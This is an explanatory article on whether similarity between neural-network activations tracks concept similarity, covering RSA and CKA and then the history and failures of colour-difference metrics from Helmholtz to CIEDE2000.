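# Does similarity between internal activations track concept similarity in neural networks?

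## How similarity between activations and between concepts is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph or a word, each unit produces a number called its activation. One layer's activations for an input form an activation vector. If a layer has 512 units, its activation vector has 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. Anyone with access to the network can therefore calculate the distance between the points for any two inputs.

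Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, rely heavily on distances between activation vectors to draw two kinds of inference, neither of which follows automatically. If photographs of a wolf and a dog produce nearby vectors and a photograph of a teapot produces a distant one, researchers may infer that wolves and dogs are alike for the network in something like the way they are alike for people. If two networks show the same pattern of distances, researchers often infer that both have learned the same thing. Scientists have tried since the nineteenth century to represent the similarity of colours as distances, and the failures of these attempts have been measured well, so colour is still one of the best examples of what can go wrong.

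Here, a concept is a category or property that can apply to many inputs, such as red, dog or furniture. Networks produce vectors for inputs, not for concepts, so researchers who want a single vector for "dog" have to construct one. They usually average the vectors of many dog pictures, or look for a direction in activation space along which dog pictures differ from everything else.

### Where a concept similarity structure comes from

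To test whether activation distances track concept similarity, a researcher needs to compare them with a concept similarity structure, which is a pattern of which concepts in a set are more similar to which. This structure can come from people, the design of a task or a formal classification.

Measures of concept similarity most often come from people. Raters can score how alike pairs of objects are or pick the odd one out of three. Researchers can also infer similarity from behaviour, since people confuse similar things more often and take longer to tell them apart. Psychologists have long mapped such data using multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space of few dimensions so that the distances between them match the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of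 this tool from mid-century psychology to present comparisons of humans and machines.

A designed task gives a more reliable measure of concept similarity than asking people does. If an experimenter generates shapes by varying width and curvature in known steps, the distance between two shapes can be calculated from those steps. A classification such as a biological taxonomy gives a coarser measure, in which items in the same branch count as close and items in different branches count as far apart.

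Different measures of concept similarity will probably disagree, because similarity depends on who is judging and why. *Representational Geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), a review of how neuroscientists study patterns of brain activity, describes similarity as inherently subjective. Any two different objects share some properties and differ in others, so judging their similarity requires choosing which properties to compare and how much weight to give each. A tomato is similar to a fire engine in colour and to a cucumber in where it is sold. According to the review, the right weights depend on the individual, the goal and the context. The distance between two concepts is therefore undefined until someone chooses the properties and weights, and a claim that a network matches human similarity judgements is incomplete without the instructions the raters received. Some psychologists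 also doubt that similarity behaves like a distance at all.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher has the distances among a set of inputs in each of two networks, X and Y, and human ratings of concept similarity. The researcher can ask three different questions about these data, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

The distances inside a single network, X, can be compared with an outside standard, the distances between concepts. Tests of whether the two match vary in strictness. The weakest requires only that different concepts land on different points. A stricter test requires each concept to keep its proper nearest neighbour, and a still stricter one requires all the distances to come in the right order, from the closest pair to the farthest. The strictest requires the distances to be proportional, so that a pair people judge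 twice as dissimilar lies twice as far apart. A network can preserve the order without preserving the proportions. This is enough for finding the nearest match to a picture, but it invalidates any argument that adds distances together or compares their sizes.

The representational geometry of a system is the set of distances between its activation vectors for a fixed set of inputs. Comparing the geometries of two networks requires no human judgement, and they can match perfectly even when neither network resembles people at all.

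Showing that two systems represent the same concepts requires more than comparing distances between activations. It also requires evidence about what in the inputs produces those distances and what the network does with the result. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that researchers can compare two sets of activity patterns whether or not either system represents the inputs in a meaningful way. To represent something, the patterns would at least have to carry information about it, and perhaps some further computation would have to use them. Muttenthaler and colleagues likewise note that comparing similarity patterns leaves open whether two representations capture the same information about the world.

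Two systems can also hold the same information in different geometries. The standard example is the retina, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out has all the information about a visual scene that any later brain region has, since later stages can lose information but not add it. Yet an object's category is only implicit in the retina's activity, while it is explicit in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, where a simple weighted sum of the neurons' activities, or a similarly direct readout, can recover it.

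### Distances between activation vectors

Before anyone can compare geometries, someone has to choose a distance, and the choice can decide which inputs count as neighbours. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions. For vectors x and y,

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²].

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

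cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

Correlation distance subtracts the average of each vector's entries from that vector, then takes the cosine distance between the results. It equals 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the two original vectors, so it is 0 for perfect correlation, 1 for no correlation and 2 for a perfect inverse relation. It depends only on which units are relatively high and which are relatively low, not on the overall level of activity.

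Euclidean, cosine and correlation distances can differ greatly for the same pair of activations. Suppose one input to a layer of three units produces activations (1, 2, 3) and a second produces (2, 4, 6), the same pattern at double strength. The Euclidean distance between them is about 3.7, while the cosine and correlation distances are both 0. A third input produces (11, 12, 13), the first pattern with 10 added to every unit. Its Euclidean distance from the first is about 17.3 and its cosine distance about 0.05, but the correlation distance is again 0. Two other inputs barely activate the layer, producing (0.01, 0, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is only 0.014, but their cosine distance is 1 and their correlation distance 1.5. If such faint activity is only noise, these large cosine and correlation distances are artefacts.

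In mathematics, a metric is a distance measure that is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Euclidean distance meets all three conditions, but cosine distance meets only the first. It is zero between (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6), which are different points, and it breaks the triangle inequality for vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, where the two short steps add up to about 0.59 and the direct step is 1. Squared Euclidean distance, often used because its algebra is convenient, also breaks the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the two short steps are 1 each and the direct step is 4.

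Researchers have not agreed on a single way to measure similarity. *THINGSvision*, a Python toolbox for extracting activations from deep networks, lets users choose among four measures, including Euclidean, cosine and correlation distance. Correlation distance was the classical choice in neuroscience, but van den Bosch and colleagues report strong statistical arguments for alternatives, including Euclidean distances and distances that account for correlated noise across measurement channels.

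### Second-order similarity and representational similarity analysis

Comparing two networks is difficult because unit 7 in one has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network whose units have been reordered. The order of units is arbitrary, so the reordered network should count as identical to the original, but subtracting one table of activations from the other will almost always leave a large difference.

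Activations and concepts can be compared indirectly, through the relations within each set, an idea that predates neural networks of the kind discussed here. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar the shapes of American states are, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgements closely agreed. They argued that the relations among internal representations should correspond to the relations among the things represented, and that a representation need not resemble the thing itself. For example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light.

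Second-order similarity, a more general term for second-order isomorphism, is agreement between two systems' patterns of distances rather than directly between their activations. These patterns can be compared even when the systems have only their inputs in common, because each distance corresponds to a pair of inputs, not to particular units.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, built this idea into a general method for neuroscience. They wanted to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models, but no one could specify which neuron, or which small volume of a brain scan, corresponded to which unit of a model. The method, RSA for short, has three steps.

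The researcher first presents a fixed set of inputs to each system and records the activation vector that each input produces. This vector contains either the estimated response of a chosen brain region or the values read directly from a chosen layer of an artificial network.

The next step is to build a dissimilarity matrix for each system, a square table with a row and a column for every input. Each cell holds the distance between two inputs' activation vectors. The diagonal contains only zeros and the upper half mirrors the lower, so n inputs yield n(n − 1)/2 separate distances, or 4,950 for a hundred pictures.

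In the last step, the researcher compares the matrices by listing the distances from one half of each in the same order and correlating the two lists. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between the lists fits a straight line. If there is no reason to expect a straight line, Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the input labels of one matrix many times and checks how often the correlation is at least as high as the original.

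*Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (Kriegeskorte, 2009) lists human similarity judgements, known properties of the stimuli and hypotheses alone as equally good alternatives to a network as the source of the second matrix. For instance, the theory that a brain region sorts things by category predicts small distances within each category and large ones between categories, and these predicted distances form a dissimilarity matrix. The same arithmetic can therefore compare a network with people or with another network, which is a large part of why the two comparisons get mixed up.

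The method spread quickly, and *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) reports more than 3,300 citations of the 2008 paper. Kriegeskorte describes an early success that compared brain scans of inferior temporal cortex in humans with single-cell recordings from the same region in monkeys. The dissimilarities for the same images correlated across the species, a result that a neuron-by-neuron comparison could not have produced. He also credits earlier work on artificial networks by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had been correlating distances between hidden units' activity patterns since the late 1990s.

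An RSA matrix records which inputs a system separates, and by how much, but not which property of the inputs it uses to separate them. If every red object in the set is also round, a system that responds to colour and a system that responds to shape can produce the same matrix. In the same article he suggests that, intuitively, RSA compares the represented information and not the activity patterns, which overstates what the matrices show.

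### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers mostly use a different score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to compare layers within and between networks. The common version, linear CKA, starts from dot products, whereas RSA starts from distances between inputs.

Let X be a table of activations from one network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the corresponding table from another network for the same inputs. Centre both tables by subtracting from every column its average, so that each unit's activations sum to zero across the inputs. Then

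CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped, and the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a table. YᵀX contains the dot product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. The quantity ‖YᵀX‖² also equals the sum we get by computing all the dot products between inputs in each network (the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ), multiplying the two tables entry by entry, and adding up the results. CKA therefore measures second-order similarity. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

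Rotating or reflecting all the activation vectors together, or reordering the units, doesn't change the score, because these operations preserve the dot product between any two inputs' activation vectors. Multiplying all activations by the same positive number also leaves the score unchanged, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

A general linear map can change the CKA score because it can stretch some directions more than others or shear the space. For example, if a layer of two units places red at (0, 0), orange at (1, 0) and blue at (0, 2), red's nearest neighbour is orange. Multiplying the first unit's activations by ten moves orange to (10, 0), which makes blue red's nearest neighbour. The CKA between the original layer and the stretched one is about 0.49.

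Kornblith and colleagues themselves set out an objection to this sensitivity, which is that a measure of representation should not respond to a difference that has no effect on the network's behaviour. The next layer of a network typically begins by multiplying the activations by a table of weights. If someone stretches the activations and applies the opposite stretch to those weights, the two cancel and the network's output stays the same, even though the distances between activations can change drastically.

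They prove that any score unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every layer whose activations are of full rank and which has at least as many units as there are inputs, so it cannot distinguish between such layers. They also point out that stretching affects gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which in the simplest case learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar directions of greatest variation, and hence with similar Euclidean distances between inputs. Distances between activations have also proved useful in image generation, for instance in transferring the style of one picture to another. These are good reasons to think that distances in trained networks are reproducible and not arbitrary, but they do not establish that the distances match anyone's concepts.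 Nor does a network's behaviour alone fix its geometry, because stretching one layer's activations and cancelling the stretch in the next layer changes the distances without changing the behaviour.

RSA and CKA grew up in separate communities and usually give different numbers. According to Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, the difference comes down to a missing subtraction. Write Kᵢⱼ for the dot product of inputs i and j. The squared Euclidean distance between them is

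Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row of the dissimilarity matrix, and the second is constant down each column. Centring the matrix so that every row and column sums to zero removes both terms. This leaves the centred matrix of dot products multiplied by −2, a factor that cancels when two such matrices are compared by cosine similarity. Linear CKA is therefore the same as RSA with squared Euclidean distances, mean-centring and a cosine comparison. The result extends to nonlinear versions of CKA, but not to RSA with rank correlation, which Williams leaves aside because it is hard to analyse.

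Centring also allows the cosine similarity between two dissimilarity matrices to fall to zero when it should. Without centring it cannot, because distances are never negative and so the matrices always have something in common. Williams shows that with three points in a plane, the uncentred score never drops below one third, however much the two arrangements differ. He does not, however, recommend centring in every case.

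RSA and CKA scores are symmetric, but Williams and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that neither obeys the triangle inequality. If two networks both score as close to a third, the scores put no firm limit on how far apart the two can be, which makes it harder to sort hundreds of networks into families. Williams and colleagues proposed rotating one set of activation vectors to fit the other as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining difference, which is a metric.

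### Three colours on a line

A small example illustrates these measures. Three networks each have a layer with a single unit, so each colour's activation in that layer is one number. In network A, the activations for red, orange and blue are 0, 1 and 4. In network B they are 0, 2 and 8, and in network C they are 0, 4 and 1.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
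| red–orange | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| red–blue | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| orange–blue | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Every distance in B is double the corresponding distance in A, so the two lists correlate at exactly 1. In C, orange and blue have in effect swapped places, and the distances in A and C correlate at about −0.93. Three inputs are too few for either correlation to be statistically significant, because there are only six ways to assign three labels, so a perfect match occurs by chance one time in six.

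Linear CKA also gives 1 for A and B. For A and C it gives about 0.0015, close to its minimum of zero. Uncentred RSA on squared distances, with the cosine comparison, gives about 0.33 for A and C, almost exactly the floor that Williams describes. The same disagreement between A and C can therefore score −0.93, 0.0015 or 0.33 depending on the measure, and a score of 0.33 reported alone would be easy to misread as modest agreement.

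The distances in A, B and C can also be compared with human ratings. Suppose raters give red and orange a dissimilarity of 1 and each of the other two pairs a 5 (the figures are invented). Their ratings correlate with the distances in A and in B at about 0.94, and with those in C at about −0.76. On this evidence, A and B arrange the colours much as people do, unlike C.

If we exchange orange and blue in both A and B, network A places red, orange and blue at 0, 4 and 1, as C does, and B places them at 0, 8 and 2. Both networks now place red closer to blue than to orange, contrary to the raters' judgments. The correlation between A and B is still 1, and so is their CKA, because the exchange rearranges both matrices in the same way. Two networks can therefore have a perfect similarity score even when both arrange the concepts differently from the raters.

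A good match with the raters also wouldn't show what the unit in either network responds to. If the experimenter had used coloured cards, the red card might have happened to be the darkest, the orange one slightly lighter and the blue one much brighter than both. A unit that measured only brightness could then have produced the original positions in A.

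## Colour: how a similarity metric was built from barely visible differences

Colour scientists wanted to measure the distances between colours rather than invent ratings like the ones above. They built these distances from an experiment that records only whether two lights look the same.

### What colour matching establishes

In a matching experiment, an observer in a dim room looks at a small disc split into two halves. One half shows a test light, and three coloured lights, called primaries, shine together on the other. The observer adjusts the strengths of the primaries until the edge between the halves disappears. *Geometry of color perception. Part 1* (Provenzi, 2020) describes the classic experiments of this kind, by Wright and Guild, which showed that three primaries are enough to match any test light. For some test lights, the observer has to move one primary to the test side, and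 the experimenter records its amount as a negative number.

Three numbers are enough to specify a colour because the normal eye has three types of cone, the receptor cells for daylight vision. Each type reduces all the light it absorbs to one response, so two lights with very different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they produce the same three responses.

Matches also follow simple arithmetic. If two lights match, they still match after the experimenter doubles both or adds the same third light to each. The mathematician Hermann Grassmann set out such laws in 1853, and the physicist Erwin Schrödinger turned them into axioms in 1920. Colours therefore add and scale like arrows in three-dimensional space, except that no colour has a negative, because no light cancels another to give darkness.

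This space is affine, which means it has no common unit of distance for different directions. Griffin and Mylonas (2019) point out in *Categorical colour geometry* that two colour differences can be compared in it only if they are parallel. For example, we can tell from the matching data that one step from red towards white is twice as long as another, but not whether a step towards white is longer than a step towards green.

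Suppose three colours have coordinates (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), where each coordinate is the amount of one of two primaries. The second and third colours are equally far from the first. If the experimenter halves the unit for the second primary, the coordinates become (1, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 4), and the third colour is now twice as far from the first as the second is. Both sets of coordinates predict the same colour matches. Similarly, a network's output stays the same when someone stretches one layer's activations and cancels the stretch in the next layer.

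Schrödinger called the laws of colour matching the "lower colour metric". He called the study of how different two colours look the "higher colour metric", and described it as much more complicated and much less well understood.

### Riemann's line element

The mathematician Bernhard Riemann had already provided the geometry for a higher metric in an 1854 lecture, available in English as *Riemann's Bases of Geometry*. He studied continuous manifolds, collections whose members shade into one another without gaps and can each be identified by a fixed number of coordinates. In everyday life he found only two simple examples with more than one dimension, colours and the positions of perceived objects. He also noted that measuring requires a standard that can be carried from place to place. Without one, we can compare two magnitudes only when one is part of the other, and then we can tell only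 which is larger, not by how much. Colours are in much the same position when all we can do is match them.

Riemann's solution was to define length for very small steps first. The formula for the length of a small step is called a line element. With two coordinates x and y it has the form

ds² = g₁₁dx² + 2g₁₂dx dy + g₂₂dy²,

where dx and dy are the small changes in the coordinates, ds is the length of the step, and the three coefficients g can vary from point to point. Maps of the Earth need coefficients of this kind. One degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator but only about 56 at 60 degrees north, so the same step on a grid of latitude and longitude has a different length in different places. The length of a longer path is the sum of its small steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. A space measured in this way is Riemannian,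 and it may be curved.

The lecture did not contain a line element for colour. Defining one required deciding what counts as a small step of standard length, and the answer came from the study of sensation.

### Helmholtz and Schrödinger

In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber asked people to compare two stimuli, one fixed and one that he varied, and looked for the smallest difference they could detect. For many stimuli this just-noticeable difference is roughly a constant fraction of the starting intensity. Gustav Fechner took the further step of treating just-noticeable differences as equal units of sensation. If dp is a small change in sensation and dS a small change in a stimulus of strength S, then

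dp = k dS/S, which adds up to p = k ln(S/S₀),

where k is a constant and S₀ is the weakest stimulus that a person can perceive. Suppose people just notice a one per cent increase in a light. It then takes about 70 such steps to go from an intensity of 100 to 200, and about 70 more to go from 200 to 400. On Fechner's reasoning, the two changes should look equally large, although the second adds twice as much light.

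The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz extended this law to colour. According to Peruzzi and Roberti (2023), in *Helmholtz and the geometry of color space*, he had noticed in the 1850s that equal distances in his own diagram of colour mixtures did not correspond to equal perceived differences. In 1891 he published a line element for people with only two working receptor types, using measurements by his green-blind pupil Eugen Brodhun, and in 1892 he published one for normal vision. Leaving out three small constants that matter only in dim light, the second was

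dE² = (dx/x)² + (dy/y)² + (dz/z)²,

where x, y and z are the strengths of three basic colour processes in the eye. Each process follows Weber's law, and the three contributions combine as in Pythagoras's theorem.

In the version for two processes, suppose one colour has strengths (1, 4) and another has strengths (4, 1). Their mixtures lie on the straight line between them, which passes through (2.5, 2.5), and adding up dE along this line gives about 2.09. The shortest path is a curve through the dimmer colour (2, 2), along which x times y is always 4, and adding up dE along it gives about 1.96. If one just-noticeable difference is a dE of 0.01, the two colours are about 196 steps apart, although nobody has compared them directly.

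Schrödinger took up the problem in 1920 and found several faults in Helmholtz's formula, which Roberti and Peruzzi (2023) describe in *The Helmholtz legacy in color metrics*. Helmholtz had adjusted his three processes to make the formula fit the data. The formula also wrongly implied that the brightness of sunlight has two separate peaks across the spectrum. Most seriously, Helmholtz's model placed colours of equal brightness on curved surfaces in the space of mixtures. They should lie on planes, because experiments had shown that the brightness of a mixture is approximately the sum of the brightnesses of its parts.

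Schrödinger's own line element was

ds² = [a₁dx₁²/x₁ + a₂dx₂²/x₂ + a₃dx₃²/x₃] / (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃).

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are again the strengths of three processes, and the constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ are their contributions to brightness. The denominator is the total brightness, so brightness adds up as the experiments required. The formula also obeys Weber's law, because multiplying all the strengths and all the changes by ten leaves ds the same. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli noticed that an earlier version did not obey this law.

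The two formulas also imply different kinds of space. Taking the logarithm of each strength turns Helmholtz's into ordinary Euclidean space, but Schrödinger's is curved, and no change of coordinates can flatten it.

Both men had few measurements to work with. *The Helmholtz legacy in color metrics* also describes a 1946 revision by Walter Stiles, whose experiments showed that the red, green and blue processes need different Weber fractions, in the proportions 0.78, 1.0 and 4.46. The same percentage change therefore counts for much less in the blue process than in the green one. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) measured colour differences in all three dimensions for *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, and conclude that none of the line elements in this tradition survived later experiments. *The legacy of Perley G. Nutting Jr*, a review of colour discrimination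 research, gives one reason, which is that cone signals alone cannot explain how well people tell colours apart. A successful model also needs later nerve channels that respond in opposite ways to different colours.

### MacAdam's matching errors

David MacAdam, a physicist at Kodak, took a more empirical approach in 1942. He worked with the 1931 chromaticity diagram of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), a flat map of colours that leaves out brightness. On this diagram, every mixture of two lights lies on the straight line between them.

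*An instrument* (2022), a detailed blog post about MacAdam's paper, describes his apparatus. The observer looked with one eye at two half-discs of equal brightness on a plain background. Prisms gave the light from two coloured filters different polarisations, and turning a further prism changed the proportions of the two lights reaching a half-disc. The experimenter set one half-disc to a target colour. The observer then turned a wheel, which moved the colour of the other half along the line between the two filters, until the halves looked the same. He usually made 50 matches for each setting.

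An exact match was always available, so the scatter of the 50 settings measured the observer's error. MacAdam used the standard deviation of the settings to indicate how finely the eye can tell colours apart near the target. He then changed the filters so that the line ran through the same target in a different direction, and did the same for about half a dozen directions. When he marked one standard deviation on either side of the target along each line, the marks fell close to an ellipse. He did this for 25 target colours. The ellipses are so small that MacAdam drew them at ten times their true size. A just-noticeable difference is usually taken to be about three times this standard deviation.

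The ellipses differed greatly in size, shape and orientation, so steps of equal length on the diagram could represent different amounts of matching error. For illustration, an ellipse around a green might extend 0.008 from its centre along its long axis and 0.002 along its short axis, while an ellipse around a blue might extend only 0.0008 in the direction of the green ellipse's long axis. A step of 0.008 in that direction would then be one unit of matching error from the green but ten units from the blue. A step of the same length from the green along its ellipse's short axis would be four units.

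Each ellipse supplies a line element for its own neighbourhood, because its three measurements (two axes and an angle) fix the three coefficients g. The ellipses vary across the diagram, so the stretch needed to turn them into equal circles varies too. If they had been identical, a single stretch of the whole diagram would have been enough, and ordinary distance would then have worked for small differences. If the resulting space is curved, no flat diagram can make all the ellipses into equal circles, just as no flat map of the Earth can keep all distances in proportion. According to *An instrument*, MacAdam concluded that redrawing the diagram to equalise the ellipses was not worth the complication.

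Nearly all of this data set comes from one observer, Perley G. Nutting Jr., who made about 25,000 matches. This made the results more consistent than a mixed group's would have been, but left open how far they hold for anyone else. Koenderink and colleagues report that later work with more observers found considerable irregularity, including substantial differences between sessions with the same person. The ellipses are also weak evidence for any particular theory, because fundamentally different line elements can reproduce the same set about equally well.

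### CIELAB and its difference formula

Manufacturers of paint, cloth and ink needed a usable formula, even an approximate one. Some researchers looked for coordinates that would make MacAdam's ellipses roughly circular. Others worked from Albert Munsell's atlas of painted samples. Munsell had spaced his colours by asking whether one pair looked as different as another. Both lines of work led to CIELAB, which the CIE adopted in 1976.

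CIELAB gives every colour three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* coordinate runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). They are calculated from X, Y and Z, the CIE's three coordinates for colour matching, each divided by its value for a reference white:

L* = 116(Y/Yₙ)^⅓ − 16

a* = 500[(X/Xₙ)^⅓ − (Y/Yₙ)^⅓]

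b* = 200[(Y/Yₙ)^⅓ − (Z/Zₙ)^⅓]

The cube root makes a given amount of extra light count for less when there is already a lot of it, much as in Weber's law. A grey card that reflects only 18 per cent of the light has an L* of about 49.5, roughly halfway between black and white. For very dark colours, a straight-line formula replaces the cube root.

The difference between two colours is then the ordinary Euclidean distance between their coordinates:

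ΔE = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²].

The E stands for *Empfindung*, the German word for sensation. Take two brownish oranges with coordinates (50, 20, 30) and (52, 23, 24). They differ by 2 in L*, 3 in a* and 6 in b*, so

ΔE = √(4 + 9 + 36) = √49 = 7.

The CIE intended a ΔE of 1 to be about one just-noticeable difference, but later work found that one just-noticeable difference is closer to a ΔE of 2.3. By that estimate, the two oranges are about three just-noticeable differences apart.

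Using Euclidean distance assumes that perceived differences fit into a flat three-dimensional space. Griffin and Mylonas describe whether they do as an empirical question. CIELAB has nevertheless spread far beyond industry because it is convenient, and researchers now use it as a standard for testing what language models know about colour.

### What CIEDE2000 corrects

CIELAB turned out to be uneven, especially for strong colours, where it exaggerates differences, and for blues. The CIE's current standard, CIEDE2000, keeps the CIELAB coordinates but changes the distance formula. It splits each difference into lightness, chroma (the strength of a colour, measured by its distance from grey) and hue. In its usual form it is

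ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T(ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)].

The three S terms weight each kind of difference according to where the colours lie. The R_T term corrects for blues, where the regions of similar colours are tilted in CIELAB. The primes mark a further adjustment to the a* coordinate, which improves the results for near-greys. Koenderink and colleagues note that these terms come from several sets of judgements about small but visible differences, and that the terms made the formula much better at predicting which mismatches industry would tolerate.

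The correction for chroma, S_C, is 1 plus 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours. The 1976 formula gives a difference of 7 between a light grey at (80, 0, 0) and a slightly yellowish grey at (80, 0, 7), and also between a strong yellow at (80, 0, 80) and a stronger one at (80, 0, 87). CIEDE2000 gives about 6.0 for the greys and about 1.5 for the yellows.

Because of these improvements, CIEDE2000 is not strictly a metric. Griffin and Mylonas point out that it sometimes breaks the triangle inequality. It also does not define distance by adding up small steps, as a Riemannian metric does. It gives a distance of about 28.6 between the grey at (80, 0, 0) and the yellow at (80, 0, 80), but if we divide the line between them into eight equal steps and add up the eight distances, the total is about 33.7.

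### From small differences to large ones

The experiments behind these metrics measured small colour differences, mostly at or near the smallest that people can see. Estimating the difference between red and blue from these measurements requires two assumptions. The first, from Fechner, is that every just-noticeable difference is the same amount of perceived difference, so a just-noticeable step between two greens equals one between two purples. The second is that the perceived difference between distant colours is the sum of the small differences along the shortest path between them. Helmholtz and Schrödinger built this sum into their geometry, and CIELAB relies on the same idea when it applies one distance formula to both near and distant pairs.

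Neither assumption follows from the matching data. We cannot infer from an observer's failure to tell two greens apart whether green looks more like yellow than like blue. Griffin and Mylonas consider it reasonable to treat perceived difference as proportional to the number of just-noticeable steps when the difference is small, but doubtful when it is large. Later experiments on large colour differences have contradicted the idea that small differences simply add up.

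## Colour: tests that the metrics failed

In the late 1960s Deane Judd, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, pointed out two ways that perceived colour differences depart from the standard metrics. Differences in hue are too large to fit a flat space, and large differences of any kind are smaller than the sum of the small differences that make them up. Curving the space can solve the problem with hue but not the one with large differences.

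### The superimportance of hue

Colours of equal lightness can be arranged around a central grey, with hue as the angle and chroma as the distance from the centre. On a flat plane, a circle's circumference is 2π (about 6.28) times its radius, so if a certain red is 10 just-noticeable steps from grey, the full circle of hues at that chroma should be about 63 steps around. Using a formula for differences between Munsell colours, Judd calculated that hue differences count for about twice as much as they would on a flat plane, which makes the circle about 126 steps around. He called this the superimportance of hue.

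A flat disc cannot have such a long edge, but a ruffled surface like a lettuce leaf can. Colour scientists have modelled Judd's effect with the smooth version of this geometry, called hyperbolic geometry. Hue superimportance is therefore evidence against Euclidean distance, and so against the original CIELAB formula, but not against Riemannian geometry in general.

The effect also depends on the colour. The conference abstract *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that people detect hue changes more easily than chroma changes in orangish colours, but detect both about equally well in purplish and greenish ones. Magnetic recordings of brain activity showed the same difference between orangish and purplish discs.

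### Diminishing returns

Suppose colour B lies on the shortest path from A to C, and the differences between A and B and between B and C are each 1. In any Riemannian space, the difference between A and C must be 2, because lengths add along a shortest path. But suppose people compress large differences, so that a path of length d produces a perceived difference of d^0.8. The two short differences are still 1, but the long one is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. A path of length 10 produces a perceived difference of about 6.3. Judd called this kind of shortfall diminishing returns.

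The condition that B lies on the shortest path is essential, because a triangle in flat space can have sides of 1, 1 and 1.74 if the path bends at B, with an angle of about 121 degrees between the two short sides. Demonstrating diminishing returns therefore requires colours that lie along a shortest path.

In *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022) showed people three grey patches in a row, with the middle patch between the other two in lightness, and asked which outer patch differed more from it. Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*. The middle patch had a lightness (L*) of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70. The outer patches differed from it by up to 30 units, and one difference was always larger than the other by 2.5, 5 or 10 units. There were 320 triads.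 The observers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each observer saw at most 70 triads, and each triad received between 200 and 350 answers.

These answers can reveal compression only because people make mistakes, and make more of them when the two perceived differences are close. Raising two differences to the power 0.8 leaves the larger one larger, so an observer who never made mistakes would give the same answers with or without compression. For example, one triad might have differences of 5 and 2.5, and another 30 and 27.5. If perceived differences add up, the gap is 2.5 in both triads and they are equally hard. With an exponent of 0.8, the gap is about 1.54 in the first triad and 1.02 in the second, so people should make more mistakes when both differences are large.

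Bujack and colleagues fitted two models to the answers. In the additive model, a function g places every grey on a scale of perceived lightness, and the perceived difference between greys x and y is their distance on that scale, |g(x) − g(y)|. The second model applies another function f to this distance, so the perceived difference is f(|g(x) − g(y)|). If f is a straight line, the two models are equivalent. If f flattens out as distances grow, a large perceived difference is smaller than the sum of the small differences it spans.

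Distances in a Riemannian space add up along every shortest path, so one path is enough for the test. Along that path, a Riemannian metric can only make some steps longer than others, and g can do the same by stretching the lightness scale in some places and squeezing it in others. The additive model therefore covers every Riemannian metric along that path. If no choice of g fits the answers, no Riemannian metric does, whatever its curvature elsewhere.

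The best-fitting f flattened out. When tested on answers left out of the fitting (cross-validation), the model with f predicted people's choices substantially better than the additive model. A metric fitted to small differences can therefore be accurate for neighbouring colours but overestimate the difference between distant ones.

### How secure the result is

In *Proximity matters* (2022), a commentary accompanying the study, the vision scientist David Brainard considers the test compelling because it rejects such a general class of models, but he adds two caveats.

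Bujack and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the line of greys from black to white is a shortest path. Brainard finds this natural, since it would be surprising if the shortest route from a dark grey to a light grey went through a colour and back. But if it did, the shortfall could come from a bent path, as in the flat triangle above.

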